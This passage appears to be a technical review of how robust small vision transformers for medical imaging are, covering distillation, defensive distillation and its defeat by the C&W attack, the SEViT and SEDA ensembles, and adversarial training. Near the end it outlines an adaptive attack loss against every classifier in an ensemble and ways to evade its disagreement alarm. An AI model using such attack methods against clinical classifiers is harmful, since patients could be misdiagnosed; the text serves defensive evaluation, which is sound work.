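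Two metrics are used to measure consistency. Cosine similarity compares the features of matching tiles, and top-10 accuracy is how often a tile's match is among the ten tiles most similar to it across both slides. Both are necessary because an encoder that gave every tile the same features would have a perfect cosine similarity but be useless. PLIP, an older model, comes close to this. When scanner and stain both change, its cosine similarity is 0.87, higher than H0-mini's 0.79, but its top-10 accuracy is 0.4%.

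| What changes | H-Optimus-0, top-10 | H0-mini, top-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner only | 74% | 86% |
| Stain only | 33% | 32% |
| Both | 17% | 18% |

H0-mini clearly outperforms its teacher when only the scanner changes, but the two are practically equal when the stain differs. Stains are a harder test partly because the differently stained slides are neighbouring slices of tissue, which do not contain exactly the same cells.

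Kaspar and colleagues combined the two measures into one PLISM score. They also repeated their training with a student that started from a model trained on ordinary photographs instead of from kaiko's pathology encoder.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student started from kaiko | Student started from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.490 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.526 |
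| H0-mini | 0.540 | 0.495 | 0.543 |
| UNI2-h | 0.333 | 0.484 | 0.561 |
| None | | 0.307 | 0.383 |

Students therefore do not consistently score higher than their teachers. Of the four that started from kaiko, two tie with their teachers, one scores higher and one scores lower. All four that started from photographs score higher than their teachers, though the student of H0-mini leads by only 0.003. The two pairs with tied scores still differ in the way seen in H0-mini. The student of H-Optimus-0 finds the matching tile among the top five more often than its teacher when the scanner changes (74% against 67%), but slightly less often when the stain changes (23% against 24%).

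A high consistency score does not guarantee useful features, because features can be stable by leaving out detail that a pathologist needs. The small network in the last row, trained only on photographs without a teacher, was more consistent than UNI2-h (0.383 to 0.333) but had the lowest EVA score of all (0.729). The students that started from photographs have the same weakness to a lesser degree, with EVA scores between 0.754 and 0.768.

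### Whether consistency improves diagnosis

A classifier can rank patients equally well on two scanners and still treat them differently. Suppose that the second scanner raises every patient's score by 0.2. The ranking is the same, so the AUROC does not change. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, everyone who scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on the first scanner tests negative there and positive on the second. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) detects such shifts:

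$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the scores from the two scanners, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their means, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances, and $s_{xy}$ is their covariance. Identical scores give a CCC of 1. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the shift in the example lowers the CCC to 0.67.

Filiot and colleagues measured AUROC and CCC on breast cancer slides from three sources (IGR, CLB and CuriMeta). The classifiers predicted inherited BRCA mutations and three receptors that guide treatment (ER, PR and HER2). The table shows some of the results, with the teacher, H-Optimus-0, first in each cell and H0-mini second.

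| Prediction and source | AUROC | CCC |
|---|---|---|
| BRCA mutation, CLB | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.42 / 0.92 |
| BRCA mutation, CuriMeta | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.88 |
| ER, IGR | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.82 |
| ER, CuriMeta | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.98 |
| PR, IGR | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.78 |
| HER2, IGR | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.74 |

The student's predictions are much more consistent across scanners and stains, but hardly more accurate. Its BRCA predictions at CLB are nearly the same on every version of a slide, but their AUROC is 0.69, so they are wrong too often to guide treatment. The consistency is still valuable to a clinic because a cut-off chosen on one scanner is more likely to work on its replacement.

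The advantage shrinks in a test across hospitals. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark covering 34 medical centres. For each tile, it counts how many of the most similar tiles have the same tissue class but come from other centres ($SO$), and how many have a different class but come from the same centre ($OS$). The score, $SO/(SO+OS)$, was 0.814 for H0-mini and 0.811 for its teacher. On 63 whole-slide tasks, H0-mini averaged 56.7 points and the teacher 54.4, but the teacher still led on gene activity.

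Training a model directly for consistency can improve both its consistency and its accuracy. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) adapts seven large encoders with matching PLISM tiles. Each encoder's average AUROC across 38 classification tasks rose by 0.009 to 0.038, but the probabilities became less reliable for four of the seven. According to the paper, its evidence concerns consistent features and classifier scores, not diagnostic accuracy in patients.

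### Badly distorted images

Noise and blur destroy information, which makes them a different problem from a change of scanner. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) gave the teacher a clean image and the student a distorted copy. Using unlabelled ordinary photographs, they trained the student to reproduce the teacher's tokens and attention weights for the clean image. They then fine-tuned the student on distorted, labelled images from each new task, including CAMELYON17, a set of lymph-node tiles with and without tumour from five medical centres.

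| Distortion of the tissue tiles | Ordinary fine-tuning | Distilled first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of pixels missing | 56.2% | 76.0% |
| Strong noise | 55.9% | 65.2% |
| Strong blur | 59.7% | 74.8% |

The gains are large, but they were measured on severe distortions. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, half the brightness range if pixels run from 0 to 1, and a technician would repeat a scan that looked like this. Alexis and colleagues also trained a separate model for each distortion and tested it on the same kind, so a clinic would have to know in advance which one to expect. Their student is a ViT-Base, the same size as its teacher. The method could train a smaller student, but these results do not show how much of the gain would remain.

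### Defensive distillation and its defeat

None of these tests involves an attacker, but Filiot and colleagues include an attack benchmark in their 2026 paper. H0-mini scored 33.7 and its teacher 42.1 (lower is better). Their table doesn't give the type of attack or its budget, so the difference is only weak evidence that a distilled model would withstand deliberate attacks.

Distillation has already failed once as a defence against adversarial attacks. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The student is as large as the teacher, and the aim is security instead of speed. They train the teacher at a high temperature, such as 100, then train the student on the teacher's softened probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the student runs at a temperature of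 1. They expected softer targets to produce a network whose output changes less when the pixels change, and reported that the success rate of attacks on one network fell from 95% to less than 0.5%.

Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that distillation does not protect a network from attack. At a temperature of 100, a network that is 98% sure of one of two classes has a gap of about 389 between their scores. When the same network runs at a temperature of 1, the other class gets a probability of about $10^{-169}$, which rounds to zero in FP32. The older attacks failed because of this rounding, a form of the gradient masking that Gupta and Ajanthan later found in binary networks. The C&W attack compares the scores directly, without the softmax, and succeeded against both distilled and ordinary networks 100% of the time.

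Ordinary distillation does not inflate robustness scores in this way, because its teacher was trained at a temperature of 1. Distilling a model to save computing power therefore neither protects the student nor makes it appear protected.

### Learning from attacked images

Adversarial distillation adds a teacher to adversarial training. At each step the software attacks the student's current version, producing an altered image $x'$, and trains the student to give $x'$ the probabilities that an already robust teacher assigns. In the two-class version that Lee and Chung (2026) analyse in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, the loss is

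$$L = \sigma(t)\,\ell(z) + \sigma(-t)\,\ell(-z), \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1+e^{-z}).$$

The teacher's score for the correct class on the clean image is $t$, and the student's score for that class on the attacked image is $z$. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns a score into a probability.

A more robust teacher often fails to produce a more robust student, and can produce a less robust one. Lee and Chung trace this to images that a small network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained each of four CNNs 60 times on small photographs, using six training methods with ten random starts each, and counted the training images that all 60 versions of a network got wrong under attack.

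| Network, from smallest to largest | Images that every version got wrong |
|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 |

The larger networks learned most of the images that MobileNet-V2 failed to learn, so the images themselves are not faulty. They cause problems when a large teacher makes a confident prediction on one of them. The derivative of the loss with respect to the student's score $z$ is $\sigma(z) - \sigma(t)$, where $t$ is the teacher's score. Suppose the student finds nothing useful in the image and its score is 0. If the teacher's score is also 0, the derivative is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the image has no effect on training. If the teacher's score is 3, the derivative is 0.5 − 0.953 = −0.453, and training keeps pushing the student's score up. Since the student cannot use the feature behind the teacher's prediction, it can raise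 its score only by memorising noise in that image.

Memorised noise does not help with new images, and an attacker can exploit it. Robust accuracy on test images then peaks partway through training and declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a simplified two-layer network where the student, by design, cannot detect one of the features. They report that experiments on real photographs agree, and that a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images predicts the student's robustness well.

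The smallest students are the most attractive for a clinic's weak computer, but they are also the most likely to be harmed by a confident teacher. A developer who wants a robust student should compare several teachers on the images that the student fails to learn and prefer one whose predictions on them are less confident. The developer should also measure robust accuracy on separate validation images during training and keep the version that scores highest. Lee and Chung's experiments used CNNs and photographs, so a small medical ViT trained this way still needs its own attack test.

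## Building an ensemble that a small machine can run

An ensemble runs several classifiers on the same image and combines their predictions. This can correct one classifier's mistakes, and an image that an attacker prepared for one classifier may fail against the rest. But running several complete ViTs multiplies memory use and running time. Two research teams tried to build an ensemble that needs less of both by attaching extra classifiers to a single ViT.

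### When a vote helps, and what it costs

Suppose three models each misread 10% of X-rays. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two misread a given image is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so a majority vote misreads 2.8%. If all three misread the same images, the vote still misreads 10%, and running the two extra models doesn't improve accuracy.

In *Ensemble of vision transformer architectures for efficient Alzheimer’s Disease classification*, Shaffi, Viswan and Mahmud (2024) fine-tuned four transformers (ViT, DeiT, Swin and BEiT) to sort brain scans into four stages of dementia. The best single model, DeiT, classified 98.43% of 1,280 test images correctly. A majority vote of Swin, BEiT and DeiT reached 99.29%, cutting errors from 20 to nine. Adding ViT, the weakest of the four, raised the number of errors to 12. The three-model vote was the best of 22 combinations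 of models and voting methods tried on the same test images, so the gain on new scans will probably be smaller.

They also compared hard voting, which counts the models' predicted labels, with soft voting, which adds up their probabilities, and found hard voting better for ensembles of three or four models. That comparison is doubtful because, in three of the four three-model ensembles, soft voting has exactly the same five scores as soft voting with the first two models alone. The software may never have counted the third model.

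Shaffi and colleagues say the extra time and memory an ensemble needs are a drawback. On the clinic machine assumed earlier, three models the size of ViT-Base would take 2.9 hours to process a slide of 10,000 tiles, compared with 58 minutes for one. For 60 chest X-rays a day, the extra time would hardly matter.

### Several classifiers on one network

The Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) of Almalik and colleagues runs the ViT once and adds a classifier after each of the early blocks. They got the idea when they attacked a ViT and compared its tokens for the original and altered images after every block. The tokens differed little in the early blocks and much more in the last ones, so a classifier that uses the early tokens might still be right when the ViT's final classifier is wrong.

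The added classifiers read the patch tokens because the class token does not yet contain enough information at that depth. Almalik and colleagues trained one classifier for each block and found that the first five were enough. The ensemble takes a majority vote among these five and the ViT's own classifier, so an attack that changes only the ViT's answer changes one vote in six.

The table shows accuracy on the tuberculosis X-rays and on retinal photographs, which the models sorted into healthy and diabetic eye disease.

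| Test images | X-ray, ViT | X-ray, SEViT | Retina, ViT | Retina, SEViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.38% | 94.64% | 97.64% | 85.62% |
| FGSM, budget 0.03 | 55.65% | 89.28% | 16.53% | 80.97% |
| PGD, budget 0.003 | 92.17% | 94.35% | 1.40% | 78.06% |
| PGD, budget 0.03 | 32.32% | 88.41% | 0% | 77.64% |
| AutoPGD, budget 0.03 | 21.30% | 86.51% | 0% | 79.03% |
| C&W | 47.83% | 93.62% | 9.00% | 78.33% |

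On X-rays, SEViT loses less than two percentage points of clean accuracy, or about 12 more errors in a test set of roughly 700 images. On retinal photographs it loses 12 points, or about 88 more errors in roughly 730 images. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. The calculation is in the section on testing the installed model.

The early classifiers hold five of the six votes, so they can overrule the ViT even when it is right. Diabetic eye disease can begin with tiny red dots in the retina, and the first few blocks may not yet have combined enough information to detect them. Tuberculosis may be easier to detect in the early blocks because it changes larger areas of the lung. But if the tuberculosis and normal X-rays came from different hospitals, an early block could also separate them by contrast alone. Almalik and colleagues did not test images from another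 scanner, or with added noise or blur, so their results don't show how well the ensemble handles ordinary changes like these.

### How many votes to use

Six votes between two possible answers can tie 3–3, and the paper doesn't explain how SEViT breaks ties, although the rule can matter a great deal. Almalik and colleagues also tested smaller ensembles, combining the ViT with one to four of the early classifiers, chosen at random. These are the accuracies, averaged over five trials.

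| Early classifiers | Total votes | X-ray, clean | X-ray, PGD (0.03) | Retina, clean | Retina, PGD (0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 94.25% | 66.20% | 84.30% | 42.06% |
| 2 | 3 | 95.26% | 85.94% | 87.87% | 78.64% |
| 3 | 4 | 94.72% | 87.51% | 85.50% | 78.01% |
| 4 | 5 | 95.30% | 88.26% | 85.40% | 79.50% |

PGD at this budget fools the ViT on every retinal photograph, so an ensemble with two votes can be right only when the early classifier is right and the tie-breaking rule picks its answer. The 42.06% in the first row therefore depends on both the tie-breaking rule and the quality of the early classifier.

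Adding two early classifiers to the final one gives an odd number of votes, which prevents ties between two classes. Two early classifiers do nearly as well as five and have the highest clean accuracy on retinal photographs, so there is little reason to add more for a two-class task on a small machine.

### Disagreement as an alarm

The same classifiers can raise an alarm. On a normal image they should mostly agree, while an attack on the ViT should set its answer apart from the others. Almalik and colleagues measure the disagreement between two classifiers with KL, the distance between probabilities that also appears in the distillation loss. If $q_i$ is the list of class probabilities from classifier $i$, including the ViT's own, they compute

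$$\lVert A\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j \mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,q_j)^2}$$

and flag the image if the result exceeds a chosen threshold.

If one of two classifiers gives tuberculosis a probability of 90% and the other gives it 80%, their disagreement score is about 0.06. If the other gives it only 10%, the score rises to 2.5. A threshold of 1 would accept the first image and flag the second.

For images that had fooled the ViT, the alarm reached an average AUROC of 0.93 against PGD, AutoPGD, C&W and a similar many-step attack. Its AUROC was 0.76 against FGSM on retinal photographs. It did worse on images with very small changes, but most of those had not fooled the ViT.

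False alarms are the main practical obstacle, especially on retinal photographs. SEViT's accuracy on unaltered retinal photographs is 12 points lower than the ViT's, so on at least 12% of them the ViT was right and at least three of the five early classifiers disagreed with it. In a clinic that takes 60 photographs a day, an alarm triggered by such disagreement would go off about seven times a day. A higher threshold would reduce the number of false alarms but miss more attacks.

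### Why each added classifier is larger than the ViT

Imam, Almakky and colleagues (2023), in *SEDA*, count 625.2 million parameters in each of SEViT's added classifiers. That is about seven times as many as in the whole ViT, which has about 86 million.

The size comes from the way the classifier reads the tokens. It joins all 196 patch tokens into a single list of 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers and connects every number in the list to every output of its first layer. Almalik and colleagues describe the classifier as an MLP with four layers but don't give the layer widths in the paper. Widths of 4,096, 2,048, 128 and 2 fit the reported total:

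| Layer | Weights |
|---|---|
| 150,528 × 4,096 | 616.56 million |
| 4,096 × 2,048 | 8.39 million |
| 2,048 × 128 | 0.26 million |
| 128 × 2 | 256 |

Adding the biases, one number per output, brings the total to 625.22 million. Three such classifiers have 1,875.66 million parameters, exactly the number Imam and colleagues report. Other combinations of widths could come close, but they would all need a very wide first layer, which holds almost 99% of the weights here.

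The classifiers are large but do little arithmetic, because they use each weight only once per image. Three of them add 1.9 billion MACs to the ViT's 16.9 billion. The difficulty is storing and fetching the weights. In FP32, three classifiers need 7.5 gigabytes and five need 12.5. An 8-gigabyte board could not hold three classifiers along with the ViT and the operating system. INT8 would reduce the three classifiers to 1.9 gigabytes.

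### Small convolutional classifiers

Imam and colleagues replaced each large classifier with a CNN that has two convolution layers, and called the result SEViT-CNN. The 196 patch tokens form a 14 × 14 grid, and a convolution uses the same weights at every position. For example, a 3 × 3 convolution that reduces the 768 numbers per position to 128 has 9 × 768 × 128 = 0.88 million weights, and a second one, from 128 numbers to 128, has 0.15 million. The total of 1.03 million matches the size that Imam and colleagues report for each classifier. Three such classifiers add only 3.09 million weights to the ViT.

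The totals in this table combine the ViT with its added classifiers, except for the last row, which contains no ViT.

| Model | Parameters | Weights in FP32 | MACs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT-Base | 86 million | 0.34 GB | 16.9 billion |
| Three separate ViT-Base models | 257 million | 1.03 GB | 50.6 billion |
| SEViT, three added classifiers | 1,961 million | 7.85 GB | 18.7 billion |
| SEViT, five added classifiers | 3,212 million | 12.8 GB | 20.0 billion |
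| SEViT-CNN, three added classifiers | 89 million | 0.35 GB | 17.4 billion |
| SEDA's final network | 28 million | 0.11 GB | 1.0 billion |

SEViT uses less computation than three separate ViTs but over seven times as much memory. SEViT-CNN uses less of both. On the assumed clinic machine, SEViT-CNN would add about two minutes to the 58 minutes a plain ViT-Base needs per slide.

The small classifiers also did slightly better than the large ones on the tuberculosis X-rays. All attacks in the next table have a budget of 0.03.

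| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | 96.38% | 55.65% | 32.62% | 23.77% |
| SEViT, three added classifiers | 95.36% | 84.64% | 82.75% | 81.30% |
| SEViT-CNN, two added classifiers | 96.23% | 85.22% | 82.32% | 82.03% |
| SEViT-CNN, three added classifiers | 96.23% | 87.39% | 85.22% | 84.93% |
| The same, also trained on attacked images | 96.09% | 89.42% | 88.70% | 89.71% |

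SEViT and SEViT-CNN differ in clean accuracy by about six images, which could be chance. SEViT-CNN's lead under attack is also uncertain. Almalik and colleagues measured 87.51% under PGD for an ensemble with three large classifiers, compared with 85.22% for SEViT-CNN. They chose the three at random from the first five blocks, while Imam and colleagues used the first three, so the choice of blocks may matter as much as the type of classifier. The comparison does show that the ensemble does not need the large classifiers.

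Imam and colleagues also tried replacing the two-layer CNN with several versions of ResNet-50, but these larger classifiers did not help. Clean accuracy fell to 90.58% with five fine-tuned ResNets, and to 85.80% when each had two more convolution layers. Five two-layer CNNs scored 94.06%, also lower than the score with two or three. An even simpler design would average the 196 tokens and classify the average, which takes only 768 × 2 = 1,536 weights, but neither team reports trying it.

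### The final network is no longer a transformer

SEDA stands for self-ensembling ViT with defensive distillation and adversarial training, but the model a clinic would install contains no ViT. Imam and colleagues first train SEViT-CNN on original and attacked X-rays. They then record its softened probabilities for both kinds of image and train a new CNN with five convolution layers to reproduce them. After training, this CNN reads the X-ray directly, without attention or a vote.

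The paper's claim that SEDA is "70 times" lighter compares this CNN with the ViT plus three of SEViT's large classifiers:

$$\frac{85.64 + 1{,}875.66}{27.79} = 70.6.$$

Most of the ratio comes from the size of SEViT's classifiers. The final network has only about three times fewer parameters than the plain ViT, but it uses 17 times fewer MACs, which makes it attractive for a slow processor.

The published running times need correcting before a clinic can compare them. Imam and colleagues list inference times, without units, of 7.06 for the plain ViT, 12.87 for SEViT, 1.20 for SEViT-CNN and 0.96 for SEDA. SEViT-CNN contains the whole ViT, so it can't be six times faster than the ViT. The table marks the two ensembles' parameter counts with a plus sign to show that they are added to the ViT's, and the times evidently cover only the added parts too. The full times would then be 19.93 for SEViT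 and 8.26 for SEViT-CNN. Although the table makes SEDA and SEViT-CNN look almost equal, SEDA is about nine times faster.

If the times are in milliseconds, SEViT probably spends most of its extra time reading weights from memory. The GPU in these tests, a Quadro RTX 6000, can read about 672 gigabytes per second, so it needs at least 11 milliseconds to read 7.5 gigabytes of weights. The Jetson Orin Nano doesn't have enough memory to hold the weights, but if it did, it would need 74 milliseconds to read them.

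The throughput figures for the two ensembles are less credible. Imam and colleagues list almost 125,000 images a second for the three small CNNs. At about 1.06 billion FLOPs per image, that would take 133 trillion FLOPs per second, around eight times the card's peak FP32 speed. They may have added up the throughputs of the three classifiers. Because the classifiers run one after another, this would overstate the ensemble's throughput ninefold.

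### Which model the attacks targeted

SEDA's robust accuracy looks better than any ensemble's. The table compares SEDA with a CNN of the same size that Imam and colleagues distilled from the plain ViT, without an ensemble or attacked training images. It also includes a small three-layer CNN that they trained on the plain ViT's answers to simulate someone stealing the model.

| Model | Clean | FGSM (0.03) | PGD (0.03) | AutoPGD (0.03) |
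|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA | 94.86% | 89.86% | 90.87% | 92.46% |
| CNN distilled from the plain ViT | 94.71% | 84.64% | 86.67% | 90.87% |
| Thief's copy of the plain ViT | 84.57% | 82.75% | 82.61% | 83.77% |

Imam and colleagues do not state which model they attacked to produce the altered images, but it was probably the plain ViT. They used SEViT's fine-tuned ViT and the same attack software, and the instructions for Almalik and colleagues' code list the ViT as the target. The two papers also report identical accuracies for the plain ViT under FGSM. In *On enhancing the robustness of Vision Transformers* (2023), a related paper on the same disease, Imam, Huzaifa and Azz expected images "generated specifically for the vision transformer" not to fool a distilled CNN.

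The scores support this reading. AutoPGD is normally the strongest of the three attacks, yet it did the least damage to SEDA, and single-step FGSM did the most. That order would be surprising if the attacks had used SEDA's own gradients. AutoPGD may have fitted its changes so closely to the ViT that they worked less well on a different network.

The clearest evidence is that PGD lowers the accuracy of the thief's copy by only two points, even though the copy has no defence. A direct PGD attack with the same budget would almost certainly do far more damage to an undefended network. SEDA's high scores therefore mainly show that images made to fool a ViT often fail to fool a CNN, which other researchers had already found. They don't show how well SEDA would withstand a direct attack. SEDA uses defensive distillation, but the C&W attack defeated that method years earlier.

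SEDA correctly classifies 96.38% of the FGSM images with a budget of 0.003, but only 94.86% of the unaltered ones. For a CNN distilled from SEViT after training on attacked images, accuracy rises from 93.86% on clean images to 97.97% under PGD at the same budget, a gain of about 28 images. These gains are unexpected, because changes of less than one grey level should hardly affect a network they were not designed for. One possible cause is that some test images, or their attacked versions, were also among the training images. The published algorithm collects the teacher's predictions "for all images in the dataset", and the paper doesn't make clear whether that includes the test set.

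Imam and colleagues also claim that SEDA is harder to copy, which would make it harder for an outsider to prepare a transfer attack. Their comparison gives no evidence that distillation made the model harder to copy. An attacker's copy of SEDA reaches 81.86% clean accuracy, against 84.57% for a copy of SEViT-CNN made before SEViT-CNN was trained on attacked images. After that training, a copy of SEViT-CNN scores 81.43%, slightly below the copy of SEDA.

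### What an attacker who knows about the ensemble could do

SEViT's published results have the same limitation, though Almalik and colleagues state that their attacks were gray-box. On retinal photographs, raising the PGD budget tenfold lowered SEViT's accuracy only from 78.06% to 77.64%, and under AutoPGD accuracy rose slightly. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among their warning signs. The attack already fooled the ViT almost completely at a small budget, and it was not optimized to change the other five votes.

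Anyone can download the fine-tuned ViT and SEViT's added classifiers from the project's web page. If a clinic installed the published version, an attacker could get every weight in its ensemble.

An adaptive attack is one that takes the defence into account. For SEViT, the attacker could keep PGD as it is and replace the loss with the sum over all classifiers:

$$L_{\text{all}} = \ell\big(h(x'), y\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(g_i(x'), y\big).$$

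Here $h$ is the ViT's own classifier, $g_i$ is the classifier after block $i$, and $\ell$ is the usual loss for one classifier. Each step now changes the pixels in a direction that tends to mislead the whole ensemble. All of SEViT's parts are differentiable, so the attacker needs no special method to compute the gradient.

This attack would test the assumption behind SEViT. The early tokens moved little when the attack followed the gradient of the final answer, but an attack aimed at the early classifiers would be designed to move those tokens. The first layer of each large classifier also adds up 150,528 weighted inputs, so many small changes could shift its output a lot. But the attacker has to win at least half of the votes with a single altered image, which is harder than changing one answer. SEViT could therefore keep some of its advantage, particularly on X-rays, where the plain ViT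 already withstands very small changes fairly well.

The disagreement alarm would add little protection. If the attack makes all six classifiers give the same wrong answer with similar confidence, the disagreement is close to zero and the image looks normal. An attacker who struggled to achieve this could add the disagreement score to the loss as a penalty.

Almalik and colleagues suggest that choosing some of the early classifiers at random for each image should help against an attacker who knows the whole system. But choosing two of five classifiers gives only ten ensembles, and an attacker can average the gradients over all ten. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that a random choice among different models can mislead standard PGD when the attacker skips this averaging, but that AutoAttack was still very effective against the same ensembles.

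No white-box test of SEViT appears to have been published. Almalik and colleagues left white-box tests and attacks designed for transformers to future work, and Almalik's master's thesis of December 2022 again describes only gray-box tests. They cite two discouraging findings about other models: an ensemble of a CNN and a ViT failed against white-box attackers, and an attack on a ViT becomes stronger when it targets the intermediate blocks as well as the final class token.

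The closest available comparison is a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which also combines predictions from several depths of one network. In addition, it gives the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. They then used standard adaptive methods to attack it on two sets of small photographs, with a budget of 8/255.

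| Photographs | Robust accuracy before | With adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 48% | 14% |

This shows that combining predictions from several depths of one network is not enough to stop an attacker who targets all of them. SEViT's robustness may not fall as far, because the networks, images and methods of combining predictions all differ. SEViT with a fixed set of classifiers may be easier to test properly, because it lacks the random noise that made the other defence hard to attack.

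Even then, a single PGD run would not be enough. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes a model that appeared to keep 90.8% accuracy under attack when its true robust accuracy was below 20%. An ordinary convolutional network placed in front of the classifier caused the misleading result, even though the model had no rounding or other step that blocks gradients. A team testing SEViT-CNN should therefore add AutoAttack and an attack that needs no gradient, and check that every altered image stays within the budget. Zhang and colleagues had to correct the first version of their analysis because a bug had made the changes ten times too large.

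A small hospital could run the basic test overnight on the same desktop computer that classifies its X-rays during the day. Computing a gradient takes roughly three times as much work as classifying an image, or about one second per step for SEViT-CNN at the speed assumed earlier. Running twenty attack steps against the ensemble on each of 700 test X-rays would take about four hours.

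## Adding adversarial training or input cleaning on a small budget

A clinic whose model does badly in an attack test can retrain it on attacked images or clean each image before passing it to the model. Retraining takes extra computing power once, and the clinic can rent a GPU for it or leave it to the supplier, whereas cleaning uses the clinic's own computer for every patient. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a paper on radio signals, reports that a ViT took 0.21 seconds with or without adversarial training, while a different defence, called NR, took 2.43 seconds.

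### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\leq\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, which the software approximates with PGD because nobody can solve it exactly for a large network. The minimisation outside is ordinary training on the images that PGD produces.

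Each PGD step needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Updating the weights takes one more of each. With 10 PGD steps, a training step therefore needs 11 forward and 11 backward passes instead of one of each, so training takes about 11 times as long.

The defence usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat too, as *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes. Suppose a model adds up one strong sign of disease, worth 1, and 100 faint signs, each worth 0.02. On a clean image the total is 3. An attacker who can lower every input by 0.03 turns each faint sign into −0.01 and the strong one into 0.97, so the total falls to −0.03 and the model misses the disease. A model that ignored the faint signs would still score 0.97. Adversarial training pushes the model towards ignoring them, even though they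 help on clean images.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on the strength of the attack. When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues adversarially trained their kidney-cancer ViT, its AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.938 on clean tiles and from 0.944 to 0.932 under their weakest PGD attack. The training helped only against the stronger attacks, raising AUROC from 0.908 to 0.922 under the middle-strength attack and by much more under the strongest.

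### Why stored attack images are a poor substitute

Adversarial training takes less compute if the developer attacks each training image once, stores the results and trains on them as extra data. Over 50 passes through the data, standard 10-step adversarial training computes 500 attack gradients per image, while the stored set needs only 10. But the stored attacks were computed against the model as it was before training. Once the weights change, other alterations do more damage, and an attacker will compute those on the finished model. SEDA probably used a stored set of this kind.

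Sadik and colleagues report that adversarial training raised their skin-disease ViT's accuracy on attacked images from 27.6% to 90.0%. They leave "dynamic" adversarial training to future work, so their attacked images may have been a fixed set. If they generated the attacked test images before this training, the 90.0% is weak evidence of the model's accuracy against a new attack.

A fixed training set works better for ordinary image changes such as blur, because they do not adapt to the model. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 10,000 blurred or noisy photographs at a time. Despite the title, they did not compute any attacks. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to 75.3% and hardly changed accuracy on clean ones. Training on blur did not help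 with noise, or vice versa, so a clinic that expects both should train on both kinds of image.

### GreenShield-ViT

Qasaimeh, Ali and Abu Al-Haija (2026), in *GreenShield*, combined pruning with adversarial training for OCT scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. They started with ViT-B/16 and a balanced set of 24,000 scans in eight classes. After training on clean scans, they measured the average size of the loss gradient in each of the twelve blocks and removed the six blocks with the smallest averages. Accuracy fell from 96.2% to 95.6%, while removing eight blocks reduced it to 89.9%.

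They then trained the six-block model for six passes on equal numbers of clean scans, scans attacked with seven steps of PGD, and scans attacked with ten steps of BIM, a close relative of PGD. The attacks used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, and the software recomputed them at every training step. For 32 original scans, this takes 544 gradients for the attacks (32 × 7 + 32 × 10) and 96 to update the weights, 20 times as many as ordinary training. On the clinic machine assumed earlier, six passes through the 16,800 training scans would take about 12 days. A rented GPU 50 times as fast would need about six hours.

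The finished model, GreenShield-ViT, had these clean accuracies after a last round of fine-tuning on clean scans from two collections:

| Test scans | Clean accuracy | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| OCT-C8 | 92.5% | Same collection |
| OCTID | 94.78% | Used in the last fine-tuning |
| UCSD-3 | 89.20% | Not used in training |

The OCTID test had only 115 scans, so 94.78% accuracy means six errors. Inference took 46.8% less time and 33.8% less memory than with the original ViT. Both savings come entirely from the pruning.

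Qasaimeh and colleagues also corrected an error that can make a defence look stronger than it is. Pretrained ViTs expect pixel values that the software has shifted and then divided by about 0.23. If the attack adds its change after this step, the original pixels change by only 0.23 times the stated budget, so a budget of 8/255 changes them by less than two grey levels. GreenShield puts the rescaling inside the model, so the attack works on the original pixels. Qasaimeh and colleagues say that an earlier study that trained ViT-Tiny on attacked medical images overlooked the problem.

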